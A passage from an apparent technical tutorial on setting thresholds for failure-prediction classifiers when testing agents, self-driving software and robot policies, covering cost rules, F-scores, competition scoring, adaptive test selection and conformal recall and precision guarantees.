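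When several agents share one budget, the tester should give the next runs to the agent with the highest marginal precision. If 100 more runs would find seven failures in one agent or two in another, the first should get them, even if the second has had higher precision so far. This assumes that failures in both agents are equally valuable and that each run uses the same amount of the budget.

### When failures repeat

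So far we have valued every failure equally, but a developer usually learns less from the tenth example of a fault than from the first. In Kim and colleagues' juggling problem, for instance, most further failures would only have shown the same fault again.

Suppose the first example of a fault is worth 100 runs and each repeat is worth 5. If a share q of the failures in some part of the ranking reveal new faults, a failure there is worth 100q + 5(1 − q) runs on average. Above the strict threshold, a failure takes 2.5 runs to find, so even repeats are worth finding. Between the strict and middle thresholds, it takes about 14 runs, and the tester should go on only if at least 10% of the failures reveal new faults. Between the middle and loose thresholds, it takes 67 runs, and that share would have to be at least 65%.

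The share of failures that reveal new faults usually falls as testing goes on, which raises the cutoff. Once the tester expects only repeats of known faults, a failure is worth 5 runs, so only states with more than a 20% chance of failure are worth running.

But new faults may also be more common lower down the ranking, because a classifier trained on known failures tends to give its highest scores to states that resemble them. The best state to test next may then be an unfamiliar one with a 5% chance of failure rather than one with a 40% chance of repeating a known fault. If the unfamiliar failure would be worth 100 runs and the repeat 5, testing the unfamiliar state is worth 5 runs on average and testing the other only 2. The tester can't make this choice with a single threshold on the score, because it requires ranking states by the probability of failure multiplied by the failure's expected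 value. Even this ranking would rarely justify the exploratory share of runs, which ignore the score, because failures are so rare in most of the pool.

### What an F-score assumes about costs

Many papers avoid stating a cost and choose the threshold with the highest F-score, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the result is F1, which weights them equally. With β = 2, it is F2, which favours recall. Multiplying out the definitions gives a form that is easier to use:

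F_β = (1 + β²) × true positives / (β² × all failures + flagged states).

| Threshold | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Loose | 0.07 | 0.16 |

F1 is highest at the strict threshold and F2 at the middle one. Choosing a threshold by either score implicitly assigns a value to finding a failure, even though the tester never stated one.

That value for F1 follows from the effect of flagging one more state with failure probability p, which adds 2p on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises only if 2p is greater than its current value, which means p must be above half the current F1. The tester therefore stops where p equals half the best F1, as Lipton and colleagues proved in 2014. In the invented example, this cutoff is 17%, well above the 7.1% failure rate of the states between strict and middle.

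Under the cost rule, a cutoff of 0.17 means a failure is worth about 6 runs. The same argument for F2 gives a cutoff of one fifth of the best F2, or 0.067, so a failure is worth 15 runs. Few testers who choose F1 or F2 would know they had also chosen how many runs a failure is worth.

The implied value of a failure also changes with the classifier, even though the harm a failure does to users doesn't depend on how well a classifier predicts it. If a better classifier raised the best F1 to 0.8, the cutoff would rise to 0.4 and a failure would be worth only 2.5 runs. Because F1 can't exceed 1, its cutoff can't exceed 0.5, so maximizing F1 can't suit a tester who values a failure at less than two runs.

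F1 can also make a nearly useless classifier look acceptable. Birchler and colleagues tested SDC-Scissor on a cautious driving program that failed on about 19% of roads. Their logistic regression had a precision of 22.7%, a recall of 56.5% and an F1 of 0.32. Flagging every road would have given an F1 of about 0.31. If a classifier has no useful information, the threshold that maximises F1 flags everything, even when test runs are expensive.

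F-scores also depend on recall, whereas the cost rule requires only the failure rate among the next states in the ranking, which the tester learns by running some of them. An F-score is reasonable for quickly comparing classifiers on the same data, but a tester who can put even a rough value on a failure should use that value to set the threshold.

### How competitions score test selection

Competitions on self-driving cars show what happens when the scoring leaves out part of this trade-off. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, gave five tools the same suites of simulated roads and let each tool decide how many to select. They measured precision and the simulation time spent per failure, but not recall. Recall can be estimated from their averages, since each suite had about 181 roads for evaluation and about 38% of randomly chosen roads failed:

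| Tool | Roads selected | Precision | Simulation seconds per failure | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 88 | 38% | 156 | 49% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 | 46% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 | 36% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 | 56% |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 | 15% |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 | 80% |

ITS4SDC found about 55 failures per suite and DRVN about 10, although the two look fairly similar on the two published measures. The extra 44 or so failures took 54 more runs, so ITS4SDC is the better choice if finding another failure is worth more than about 1.2 runs.

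*An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) describes ITS4SDC, which reads a road as a sequence of angles and lengths, estimates the probability that the car will pass, and selects the road if that probability is 0.5 or less. If the probabilities are accurate, this cutoff suits a tester for whom finding one failure is worth exactly two test runs. It worked well here because failures were common, occurring on 39% of the 10,000 roads in the paper's own dataset.

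The organisers removed the threshold in 2026 by asking the tools to rank every road instead of selecting some. They scored each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is one minus the average position of the failing tests as a fraction of the suite's length, plus a small correction for suite size. A random order scores about 0.5. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from 0.62 to 0.80 for the four submitted tools.

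The best possible score is below 1 because only one failing test can run first. If 38% of the roads failed, as in the 2025 suites from the same dataset, a perfect order would score about 0.81, and the top tool, RoadFury, would have come close to that. This would be a large improvement on 2025, but the roads came from an already published dataset, so a tool trained on some of them would have had an advantage.

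A high APFD is also of little use if a tool often fails to produce a ranking. ITEP4SDC ranks roads by their predicted failure probability (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). It averaged an APFD of 0.79 in a related contest, but that average covers only the 5,941 of 41,600 suites for which it returned a valid order (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*).

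When failures are rare, APFD is almost equal to AUROC and has the same weakness for a tester with a small budget. The alternative classifier from the previous section, which spreads the failures evenly over its top 10,000 states, would have a slightly higher APFD than the original, but it would find 10 failures in 500 runs, compared with 85 for the original. To reflect a limited budget, a competition could count the failures among the first 500 tests.

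The choice of measure has also changed which tool ranks first in testing language-model systems. The *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) compared four tools for testing assistants that answer questions from a car owner's manual. Exida did best on failure rate, CRISP found the most failures, and ATLAS had the highest average score overall.

### Adapting the selection as results arrive

A fixed ranking ignores what the tester learns during testing. This matters for language-model agents, which can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studied how to choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. It used 824 recorded runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), covering 70 airline tasks such as booking and cancelling flights. Each task had 6 to 17 runs, and the agent passed every run on 24 of the tasks.

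They also gave each task a fixed impact score, which works like a different v for each state. A failure scores 5 points if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and requires payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. The aim is to score as many points as possible within the budget.

The comparison tested six policies by replaying the recorded runs in 30 random orders. The benchmark for all of them was an oracle, which knows every outcome in advance and takes the runs with the most points. No real tester could match it, but it shows the most that any policy could find with a given budget. The table gives each policy's points as a percentage of the oracle's:

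| Policy | How it chooses the next run | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Each task in turn | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Random | Any task with runs left | 24% | 26% | 37% | 82% |
| Failure-rate | Highest observed failure rate, with 10% of choices random | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Risk-aware | The same, with the failure rate multiplied by impact | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
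| Thompson sampling | Highest impact times a plausible failure rate drawn at random | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | The same, with help from a failure classifier | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each task's failure rate. A task with few runs has a wide distribution, so a value drawn from it is sometimes high enough for the task to be run again. With more runs, the distribution narrows and the draws stay close to the observed rate. The contextual version also trains a logistic regression on the features of every task run so far, such as whether the task involves payment, and counts the prediction for each task as two extra runs.

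The classifier helped only at the start. It added about 11 points at 50 runs and 10 at 100, after which the versions of Thompson sampling with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. By then, the tester had seen results from many of the tasks and had less need to predict them.

At 50 runs, contextual Thompson sampling collected 215 points and uniform testing collected 62. The published figures for failures per dollar imply that about 44 of the 50 runs failed under Thompson sampling, compared with 22 under uniform testing. The average failure was worth 4.9 points under Thompson sampling and 2.9 under uniform testing. Thompson sampling therefore scored 3.5 times as many points partly because it found twice as many failures and partly because those failures were more serious. The failure-rate policy, which ignores impact, found about 42 failures, but they were worth 4 points each.

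These figures come from an agent that failed in over 40% of uniformly chosen runs. With an agent that failed in 0.2% of runs, an adaptive policy would have almost nothing to learn from in its first 50 runs and would depend much more on its classifier.

The best policy recovered 86% of the oracle's result but only about 20% of the total value of the recorded failures. All the failures together were worth 1,057 points, and a policy could collect at most 250 of them, or 24%, in 50 runs.

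As the budget approaches the size of the test set, the advantage shrinks because every policy must make mostly the same runs. With 700 of the 824 runs, uniform testing reaches 81% of the oracle's result, and the adaptive policies have almost nothing left to find. They then use 22% to 23% of the budget on tasks that never fail, compared with 3% to 6% at 50 runs. Applying the cost rule would probably mean stopping earlier, because the contextual policy collects about 4.3 points per run over its first 50 runs but only about 0.5 per run between runs 300 and 500.

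The scoring gives full points every time the same task fails. A task can have up to 17 recorded runs, so 44 failures could come from a few tasks. A developer who already understood those faults would value the repeats much less, and a fair comparison would then have to reward policies for finding failures in new tasks.

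## Setting the threshold to guarantee a minimum recall or precision

Sometimes a regulator or a safety team has already set a requirement, for example that the tests must flag at least 90% of all failures, so the tester can't trade missed failures against the number of runs. In the invented example, the loose threshold meets that requirement. But a tester who has seen only 20 failures can't be sure of this, because the 95% interval for recall at that threshold runs from 68% to 99%. The tester has to set the threshold low enough to allow for an unlucky sample, and there are exact rules for calculating how low.

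### Why minimising total error neglects rare failures

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible can still miss every failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a toy problem. A robot observes a number o and fails if the sum of o and a second number, which it can't see, reaches c. Both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Given o, the chance of failure is (1 − c + o)/2, which is above one half only when o is greater than c, so the predictor with the fewest errors predicts failure only in those cases.

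When c is 1, o can never exceed 1, so the best predictor always predicts success. The robot fails 12.5% of the time, and the predictor misses every failure. The same happens whenever at least 87.5% of the samples are successes, and more training data doesn't help.

Minimising total error treats a missed failure and a wasted run as equally bad, so flagging a state reduces the expected error only if the state is more likely than not to fail. In the invented pool, only 40% of the states above the strict threshold fail, so flagging nothing is slightly more accurate than using that threshold.

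Farid and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of two rates:

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false positive rate,

where the miss rate is one minus recall and λ sets the relative importance of the two errors. Each rate is a share of its own group, so failures no longer count for less because they are rare. Farid and colleagues then prove an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the true weighted error is at most the measured one plus a margin. The bound applies to a predictor drawn at random from a trained distribution of neural networks. The margin grows as training moves that distribution further from its starting point, and shrinks as the number of training environments grows.

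The predictors read camera images and raise alarms during a run, but the bound treats each run as a single yes-or-no prediction, so the same reasoning applies to flags. In simulation, a drone crashed in 25.3% of ordinary obstacle fields and 51.4% of fields with hidden obstacles. The guaranteed limits on total error were 12.8% and 15.4%, respectively, and the measured errors were 10.1% and 12.5%. The separate limits on misses and false positives were also close to the measured rates. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. However, catching 11 out of 11 is compatible with a recall as low as 76%.

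These agents fail often, which makes the bound look better than it would for a rare failure. If only misses count, one part of the margin is

√((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N) / b,

where N is the number of training environments, b is a lower estimate of the failure rate, and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution. With 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, this part adds at least 8 percentage points at the drone's failure rate of 25.3%. At the 0.2% of the invented example it would add more than 1,000 points, and the bound would be useless.

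### A threshold from the scores of known failures

A simpler method sets the threshold without changing the classifier. The tester takes n failures that were found in random runs and kept out of training, sorts their classifier scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold just below the k-th lowest.

If the tester sets the threshold at the kth-lowest score among n known failures, a new failure is missed only if it scores below that threshold. If the new failure comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, and k of those places are below the threshold. The chance of a miss is therefore k/(n + 1). To keep this chance at or below a, the tester rounds a(n + 1) down to get k. Recall is then at least 1 − a on average.

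With 20 known failures and a = 10%, a(n + 1) is 2.1, so the tester uses the second-lowest score as the threshold, and the chance of missing a new failure is 2/21, or 9.5%. If a(n + 1) is below 1, the tester must flag everything to guarantee the recall. The tester therefore needs at least 9 known failures to promise 90% recall on average, 19 to promise 95% and 99 to promise 99%.

This argument is a form of conformal prediction. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a system that warns drivers of danger and to a robot that grasps objects. Most of the experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples, and in many, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated a quadcopter's warning system on 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest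 miss rate it could guarantee was 1/26, or about 4%.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier gives some failures very low scores, which pushes the threshold down and makes the tester flag more harmless states. Too few known failures have the same effect. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the order of the scores, with n known failures and a permitted miss rate a, must flag at least a fraction 1 − (n + 1)a of the harmless states. With 9 known failures and a 5% limit, it must flag at least half of them.

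### Recall on average and recall with confidence

"On average" here means across many testers, each with a different sample of known failures. With 29 known failures and a = 10%, the rule sets the threshold at the third-lowest score. Recall then averages 90% across testers, but any one tester has about a 43% chance of getting less.

To be more certain, the tester can use the lowest of the 29 scores as the threshold. Recall is then below 90% only if all 29 known failures are among the 90% of failures with the highest scores. This happens with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so the tester has at least 90% recall with 95% confidence. With 28 failures the probability would be 5.2%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

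If the threshold is set at the k-th lowest score among n known failures, the chance that recall is below 1 − a equals the chance of fewer than k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability a. With 46 known failures, a tester can use the second-lowest score and have 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%.

Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 failures by the exact calculation, about three times the 19 needed to limit misses to 5% on average. Luo and colleagues argue that guarantees with confidence need far more data, because the number of failures grows with 1/a² instead of 1/a. Their formula gives about 600 failures for the same guarantee, roughly thirty times the number needed for the average one, because it relies on a general-purpose inequality instead of the exact calculation.

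A guarantee that holds with a stated confidence requires the known failures to be independent, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the known failures and the new one is equally likely. Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee for drivers, most of whom will never face more than one collision, but concede that it may be less reassuring to the owner of a large fleet. For a tester, the number of thresholds matters most. A team that recalibrates with fresh failures for every new version of an agent can expect high and low miss rates to average out, but a team that sets one threshold for one release can't rely on this. When Farid and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their toy problem with a 5% limit on misses, the average miss rate stayed within the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

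Two statistical methods lead to the same rules. Neyman–Pearson classification minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a fixed limit, and the method that Tong, Feng and Li published in 2018 uses the binomial calculation above to set the threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the average guarantee to misses of unequal importance. The tester adds up the losses from the known failures that a threshold would miss, adds the largest possible loss for one failure, and divides by n + 1; the result must not exceed a. If every miss counts as 1, this gives the k-th lowest score again. If missing an irreversible failure counts as 1 and missing a minor one as 0.2, the tester can use a higher threshold when the lowest-scoring failures are minor.

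### How many states a guarantee adds

The table shows what these guarantees would require in the invented example, assuming that failures are evenly spread between thresholds. The number of flagged states is an average because it depends on which failures the tester happens to know.

| Promise | Threshold just below | States flagged on average | States needed if recall were known |
|---|---|---|---|
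| Average recall of 60% | 8th-lowest of 20 scores | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 60% recall with 95% confidence | 4th-lowest of 20 scores | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Average recall of 90% | 2nd-lowest of 20 scores | 31,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% recall with 95% confidence | Lowest of 29 scores | 70,000 | 5,000 |

The last guarantee is almost useless here because the tester would have to run 70% of the pool. The lowest-scoring tenth of the failures is scattered over 95,000 states, so a small safety margin in recall adds tens of thousands of runs. Guaranteeing 60% recall takes far fewer runs because failures are denser near the middle threshold. A tester who has to guarantee 90% recall would do better to find a classifier that ranks the lowest-scoring failures higher, or to collect many more known failures, than to accept this threshold.

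### Limiting the share of false flags

A tester may also want to promise a minimum precision, for instance before booking a test track for every flagged state. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès published in 2023, limits the expected share of false flags. It needs a calibration sample of n states drawn at random and run, most of which will be harmless. The tester then chooses among m new candidates in three steps:

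1. For each candidate, count the harmless calibration states that score at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. This is the candidate's p-value, which is small if harmless states seldom score so high.
2. Sort the candidates by p-value, smallest first.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/m, and flag the first r candidates.

If the calibration states and the candidates come from the same source, the expected share of flagged states that are harmless is at most q. The third step uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians use to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. It multiplies a p-value by m to get a conservative estimate of how many harmless candidates score that high, then compares this estimate with the number of flags.

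Suppose the tester has 10,000 calibration states and a new pool of 100,000 states like the first. At the strict threshold, about 9 harmless calibration states score high enough to be flagged, so the tester estimates that about 100 of the 150 flags in the new pool are false. The tester can therefore guarantee a precision of about 33%, while the true precision is 40%. At the middle threshold, the guaranteed precision would be about 11%, and the true precision 12%.

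In this pool, a guarantee of 90% precision would usually produce an empty list. Even with no harmless calibration state above the threshold, the method estimates 10 false flags, so the tester would have to flag at least 100 states. But about six harmless calibration states usually score as high as the top 100, which raises the estimate too far for the method to flag anything. An empty list counts as having no false flags, so the guarantee can hold on average even if the non-empty lists average less than 90% precision.

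The method also does not guarantee a minimum recall. For most testers, a precision guarantee is less useful than a recall guarantee, because they can soon measure precision by running the flagged states.

### Enclosing every dangerous state

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, the method of Arief and colleagues, is designed to miss no failures. It requires each test state to be a list of numbers, measured so that a larger number never makes the situation easier. It also requires that if the agent fails in one state, it fails in every state whose numbers are all at least as large. Arief and colleagues call this assumption orthogonal monotonicity.

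Suppose a car stays safe when the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the closing speed is 20 metres per second. Under the assumption, it is also safe in every state where both numbers are lower. These states form a rectangle with one corner at zero and the opposite corner at the state the car survived. Together, the rectangles for all survived states form a region that must be safe.

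The tester trains a neural network on the results and then looks for the highest threshold at which every unflagged state lies inside the safe region. In a two-dimensional example, Arief and colleagues found a threshold of 0.68. No failure can score below such a threshold, so recall is 100%, and the share of states flagged is an upper bound on the failure rate. The tester can estimate that share from scores alone, without running the agent again, but may need importance sampling if the share is very small. The original method assumes normally distributed states. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to most distributions without heavy tails.

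Guaranteeing perfect recall can produce many false flags. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on two tasks in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. In the first, a car cuts in front of an automated vehicle while another follows close behind. The vehicle crashed in about two of every 100,000 cases, and the upper bound on the crash rate was 5.33 times that. In the second, a network that reads traffic signs misread about two noisy images in a million, and the upper bound was 14.26 times the actual rate. If the flagged region contains every failure, these ratios correspond to a precision of 19% and 7%. Collecting the training results in batches near the predicted boundary cut the ratios to 2.49 and 9.54, but roughly doubled the computing time on the driving task.

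The bound loosens quickly as the number of inputs grows. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and the agent survives a state where each input is 0.9, that result covers 81% of all states with two inputs, 21% with 15, and 8% with 24, the number in the parking task.

The monotonicity assumption is often doubtful. Arief and colleagues describe their car-following task only as close to monotone, and when a state is a list of occupied parking bays, it isn't obvious which changes make it harsher. A tester can look for counterexamples in the results already collected. The assumption is false if the agent failed in a state milder in every respect than one it survived, or if it fails by chance on only some runs of the same state.

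### When known failures differ from the missing ones

The recall guarantees all assume that the known failures resemble those still to be found. Many testers unknowingly break this assumption by taking their known failures from states that an earlier classifier flagged.

Suppose the tester in the invented example has 29 failures, all from runs above the middle threshold, and sets the new threshold at the lowest of their scores. The true recall can't exceed 60%, because the new threshold is also above the middle one. The calculation gives 90% recall with 95% confidence, but that result applies only to failures that score above the middle threshold and leaves out the other 80. Collecting more failures in the same way would make the tester more confident without correcting the error. The tester can use weights to correct for uneven sampling only if every failing state had a known, nonzero chance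 of being run, and states below the middle threshold had no chance.

The guarantee fails if the threshold was set using failures from a weaker version of the agent and training has since moved the failures to different states, as in the invented log with stale labels. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation has a similar weakness, because its safe region is wrong if the current agent fails in states that an earlier version survived.

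Near-copies among the known failures also weaken the guarantee. If the 29 known failures are variants of 10 faults, and variants of the same fault get almost the same score, the tester has closer to 10 independent failures than 29. The chance that recall falls below 90% is then about 35% instead of 5%.

### Conformal thresholds for robot policies

Robotics researchers have recently applied these methods to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most of this work calibrates alarms on successful runs. *SAFE* (2025) sets a threshold that varies during a run, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs raises an alarm. This limits false positives but doesn't guarantee a minimum recall.

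Such a threshold can be very high when calibrated on few successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) allows 5% false alarms and calibrates on 19 successful runs per task, so the threshold is the highest score from those runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses 20 successful runs and reports that one outlier can raise the threshold enough to cause low recall.

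Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both missed failures and false alarms. Their detector uses the robot model's internal signals, and they count an alarm toward recall only if it comes no later than the failure. They test each candidate threshold twice, checking whether the calibration results would be very unlikely if recall were below its target, and whether they would be very unlikely if the false positive rate were above its limit. They accept only thresholds that pass both tests, with 90% confidence overall. If none passes, they report that no threshold is good enough.

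They tested this method in 14 experiments on simulated manipulation tasks, each with 92 to 120 failures for calibration. The table compares it with a conformal threshold based on successes alone. The figures for new tasks show how often a guarantee held on tasks absent from both training and calibration.

| False positive limit | Recall promised | Experiments with an accepted threshold | New tasks: limit held | New tasks: recall held | Conformal, familiar tasks: limit held | Conformal, new tasks: limit held |
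|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 57% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 71% | 0% |

On familiar tasks, both guarantees held in every experiment with an accepted threshold. The conformal threshold kept the false positive rate within the limit in only 57% to 71% of experiments. This difference is mostly because the conformal method guarantees the limit only on average, while the other method guarantees it with a set confidence. The conformal threshold's average false positive rate was at or below the limit in every row except one, where it was 25.1% against a limit of 25%.

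The comparison on new tasks is not entirely fair, because the first method's percentages leave out the experiments in which it accepted no threshold, which may have been the harder ones, while the conformal percentages include all 14. Several experiments also shared the same new tasks. Still, when the limit was 20%, the conformal false positive rate on new tasks was far above it, averaging 37%. Neither method's guarantee covers new tasks, because both assume data similar to the calibration data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that hardware wear and sensor drift can break this assumption even when the task stays the same.

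With about 100 known failures and a false positive limit of 20%, Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee a recall of only 35%, although the detector actually caught 58% of failures on familiar tasks. The guarantee is cautious because the method tests many thresholds and must allow for the chance that any of them did well by luck.

Limits on both errors also guarantee a minimum precision, since precision can be calculated from the base rate, recall and false positive rate. Podolinsky and colleagues obtain minimums of 58% to 71%. But about 58% of their calibration runs failed, so the lowest minimum is no better than the precision of raising an alarm on every run. The highest, 71%, comes from a guaranteed recall of 35% and a false positive limit of 20%. At the 0.2% base rate of the invented example, the same limits would guarantee a precision of only 0.35%.

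## Testing beyond the flagged states

A tester who runs only flagged states misses every failure that scores below the threshold, however many runs they do. At the middle threshold of the invented example, that is 80 of the 200 failures. To find any of them, the tester has to choose some states another way, either without regard to the score or because they differ from states already tested. Both methods usually find fewer failures per run. Researchers call the benefit "coverage", but they use the word for three different things.

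### Three meanings of coverage

In the weakest sense, a method has complete coverage if it could draw any failing state, however long that might take. In another sense, coverage is recall, and in the strictest sense it is the share of kinds of failure found. To keep these apart, it helps to call the first sense "reach", the second "recall", and only the third "coverage".

Suppose the 200 failures in the example are of four kinds, with 130, 50, 15 and 5 cases. The loose threshold catches 180 failures, which could be all the cases of the two most common kinds. Recall would then be 90%, but coverage, the share of kinds found, would be only 50%. Four runs that happened to find one failure of each kind would have a recall of 2% and a coverage of 100%. In general, a classifier with recall R can still miss every failure of a given kind if that kind makes up no more than 1 − R of all failures.

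The classifier would rarely miss a whole kind of failure if it caught each failure independently. With a 90% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five cases of the rarest kind about once in 100,000 times. But failures of the same kind tend to look alike and get similar scores, so they often fall on the same side of the threshold. If all five always had the same score, the chance of missing them all could be as high as 10%.

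### A fixed share of random runs

Yang and colleagues reserve a share of tests for exploration in their method, IRTest (intelligent resilience testing). The tester sets a threshold on the failure classifier's score and chooses a number ε between 0 and 1. For each test, the tester draws a state from the natural distribution, the mix of states the agent would meet in normal use. With probability ε, the tester runs that state whatever its score. Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing until a state scores above the threshold, and runs that one.

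If p(s) is the natural probability of state s and c is the share of states above the threshold, the probability of testing s is

q(s) = ε p(s) + (1 − ε) p(s)/c for a flagged state, and q(s) = ε p(s) for any other.

The share of tests that end in failure follows directly. Random draws fail at the base rate b and flagged draws fail at a rate equal to the precision P, so

failing share = εb + (1 − ε)P.

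At the middle threshold with ε = 5%, the expected failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 12%, or 11.4%. In 500 tests, the tester would find about 57 failures, three fewer than by drawing all 500 from the flagged states.

Using 25 of the 500 tests on random states gives up only three failures, but it is unlikely to find any that the classifier missed. Each random test has a 0.08% chance of hitting one of the 80 failures below the threshold, so the expected number found is 0.02, and the tester has about one chance in fifty of finding even one. With 150,000 tests, and a generator that keeps supplying similar states, the random tests would find about six failures below the threshold, compared with about 17,100 failures from the flagged tests.

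The tester could find more failures by directing the exploration. If the 25 runs went to states between the middle and loose thresholds, where 1.5% fail, they would find about 0.4 failures on average, nearly twenty times as many as random runs would. They would miss the 20 failures below the loose threshold, though, so some runs still have to be random if the tester wants a chance of finding every failure.

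### How long complete coverage takes

Yang and colleagues claim that their rule guarantees 100% coverage of the failure states with probability one. Every state keeps at least ε times its natural probability, so the rule will eventually reach any failing region that has a positive probability in normal use. This is coverage in the weakest sense, because the guarantee holds only as the number of tests grows without limit.

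In the example, each test has a probability of 0.05/100,000 of landing on a particular unflagged state, so the tester would need two million tests on average to run that state once. To have a 95% chance of running all 80 missed failures, the tester would need about 14.7 million tests, or 14 years at thirty seconds each. Running every state in the pool once would take 100,000 tests and find all the failures with certainty.

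When states are continuous, such as positions and angles, the probability of drawing any exact state is zero, so no number of tests covers every failing state. The rule can only reach every region, and smaller regions take longer to reach. If a kind of failure has natural probability r and lies wholly below the threshold, finding it takes 1/(εr) tests on average. For a kind with five cases in 100,000, that is 400,000 tests, compared with 20,000 if all the tests were random.

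### How exploration changes the classifier

Random runs have a more immediate use, because IRTest retrains its classifier as results come in. A classifier trained only on states it has flagged gets little evidence of the failures it missed.

Yang and colleagues tested IRTest in three simulated environments:

- In the pursuit game, three predators have to catch a prey among two obstacles, and they fail if time runs out.
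- In the navigation game, three agents have to reach three landmarks without colliding.
- In the walking task, a two-legged robot has to cross pits, stumps and grass without falling.

A walking state consists of ten numbers, including the lengths of the terrain segments. A state in either game consists of 60 numbers, the positions of all six objects over the first five frames. The tester therefore has to simulate those frames before scoring a game, which makes scoring slightly more work than usual.

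When tests are plentiful, IRTest starts with a classifier trained on a different agent. After every 5,000 tests, it trains that classifier for two passes on all the results so far. The two-pass limit is a simple guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data loses what it learned before. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 20%, average precision during 150,000 tests rose from 0.081 to 0.156 in the pursuit game, from 0.119 to 0.592 in the navigation game and from 0.182 to 0.267 for the walker.

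The next table shows the effect of ε in the pursuit game after 150,000 tests at the same threshold. The last column applies the formula for the failing share. The base rate in that formula is at most precision divided by recall. Another classifier reached 98.2% recall with 3.27% precision, so the base rate can't be higher than 3.3%.

| ε | Precision | Recall | Average precision | Share of tests that fail |
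|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7% | 10.0% | 0.127 | 35% |
| 5% | 31.5% | 14.4% | 0.145 | 30% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 24.0% | 0.156 | 20% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.2% | 0.149 | 8–9% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 0.140 | 3–6% |

More exploration lowers the share of runs that fail because it replaces flagged runs with random ones and makes the retrained classifier flag more states, with lower precision. Setting ε = 20% gave the best ranking of states, but the tester would have found about a third fewer failures than at 5%. A tester who wants to find failures now and has no later use for the classifier should prefer the smaller ε.

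Without exploration, retraining can damage the classifier. For the walker, average precision rose from 0.182 to 0.233 in the first 25,000 tests, then fell to 0.201 by the end, while recall at the threshold dropped from 41% to 4.5%. Precision also fell in the later tests, from 37% to 30%. With ε = 5%, average precision kept rising, to 0.259.

A threshold that is too high has a similar effect. In the navigation game with ε = 20%, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased final precision from 64% to 94%, but recall fell from 51% to 14% and average precision from 0.592 to 0.493. Yang and colleagues recommend 20% for ε when tests are plentiful. They found their optimum for ε by comparing only five values in the pursuit game, and they do not report how much the training runs varied, so it is a starting point at best.

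### Comparing methods at one threshold and at one recall

When tests are few, IRTest doesn't rely on retraining a large network. It scores states with a weighted average of several classifiers and adjusts only the weights:

f(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + α₃f₃(s), where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

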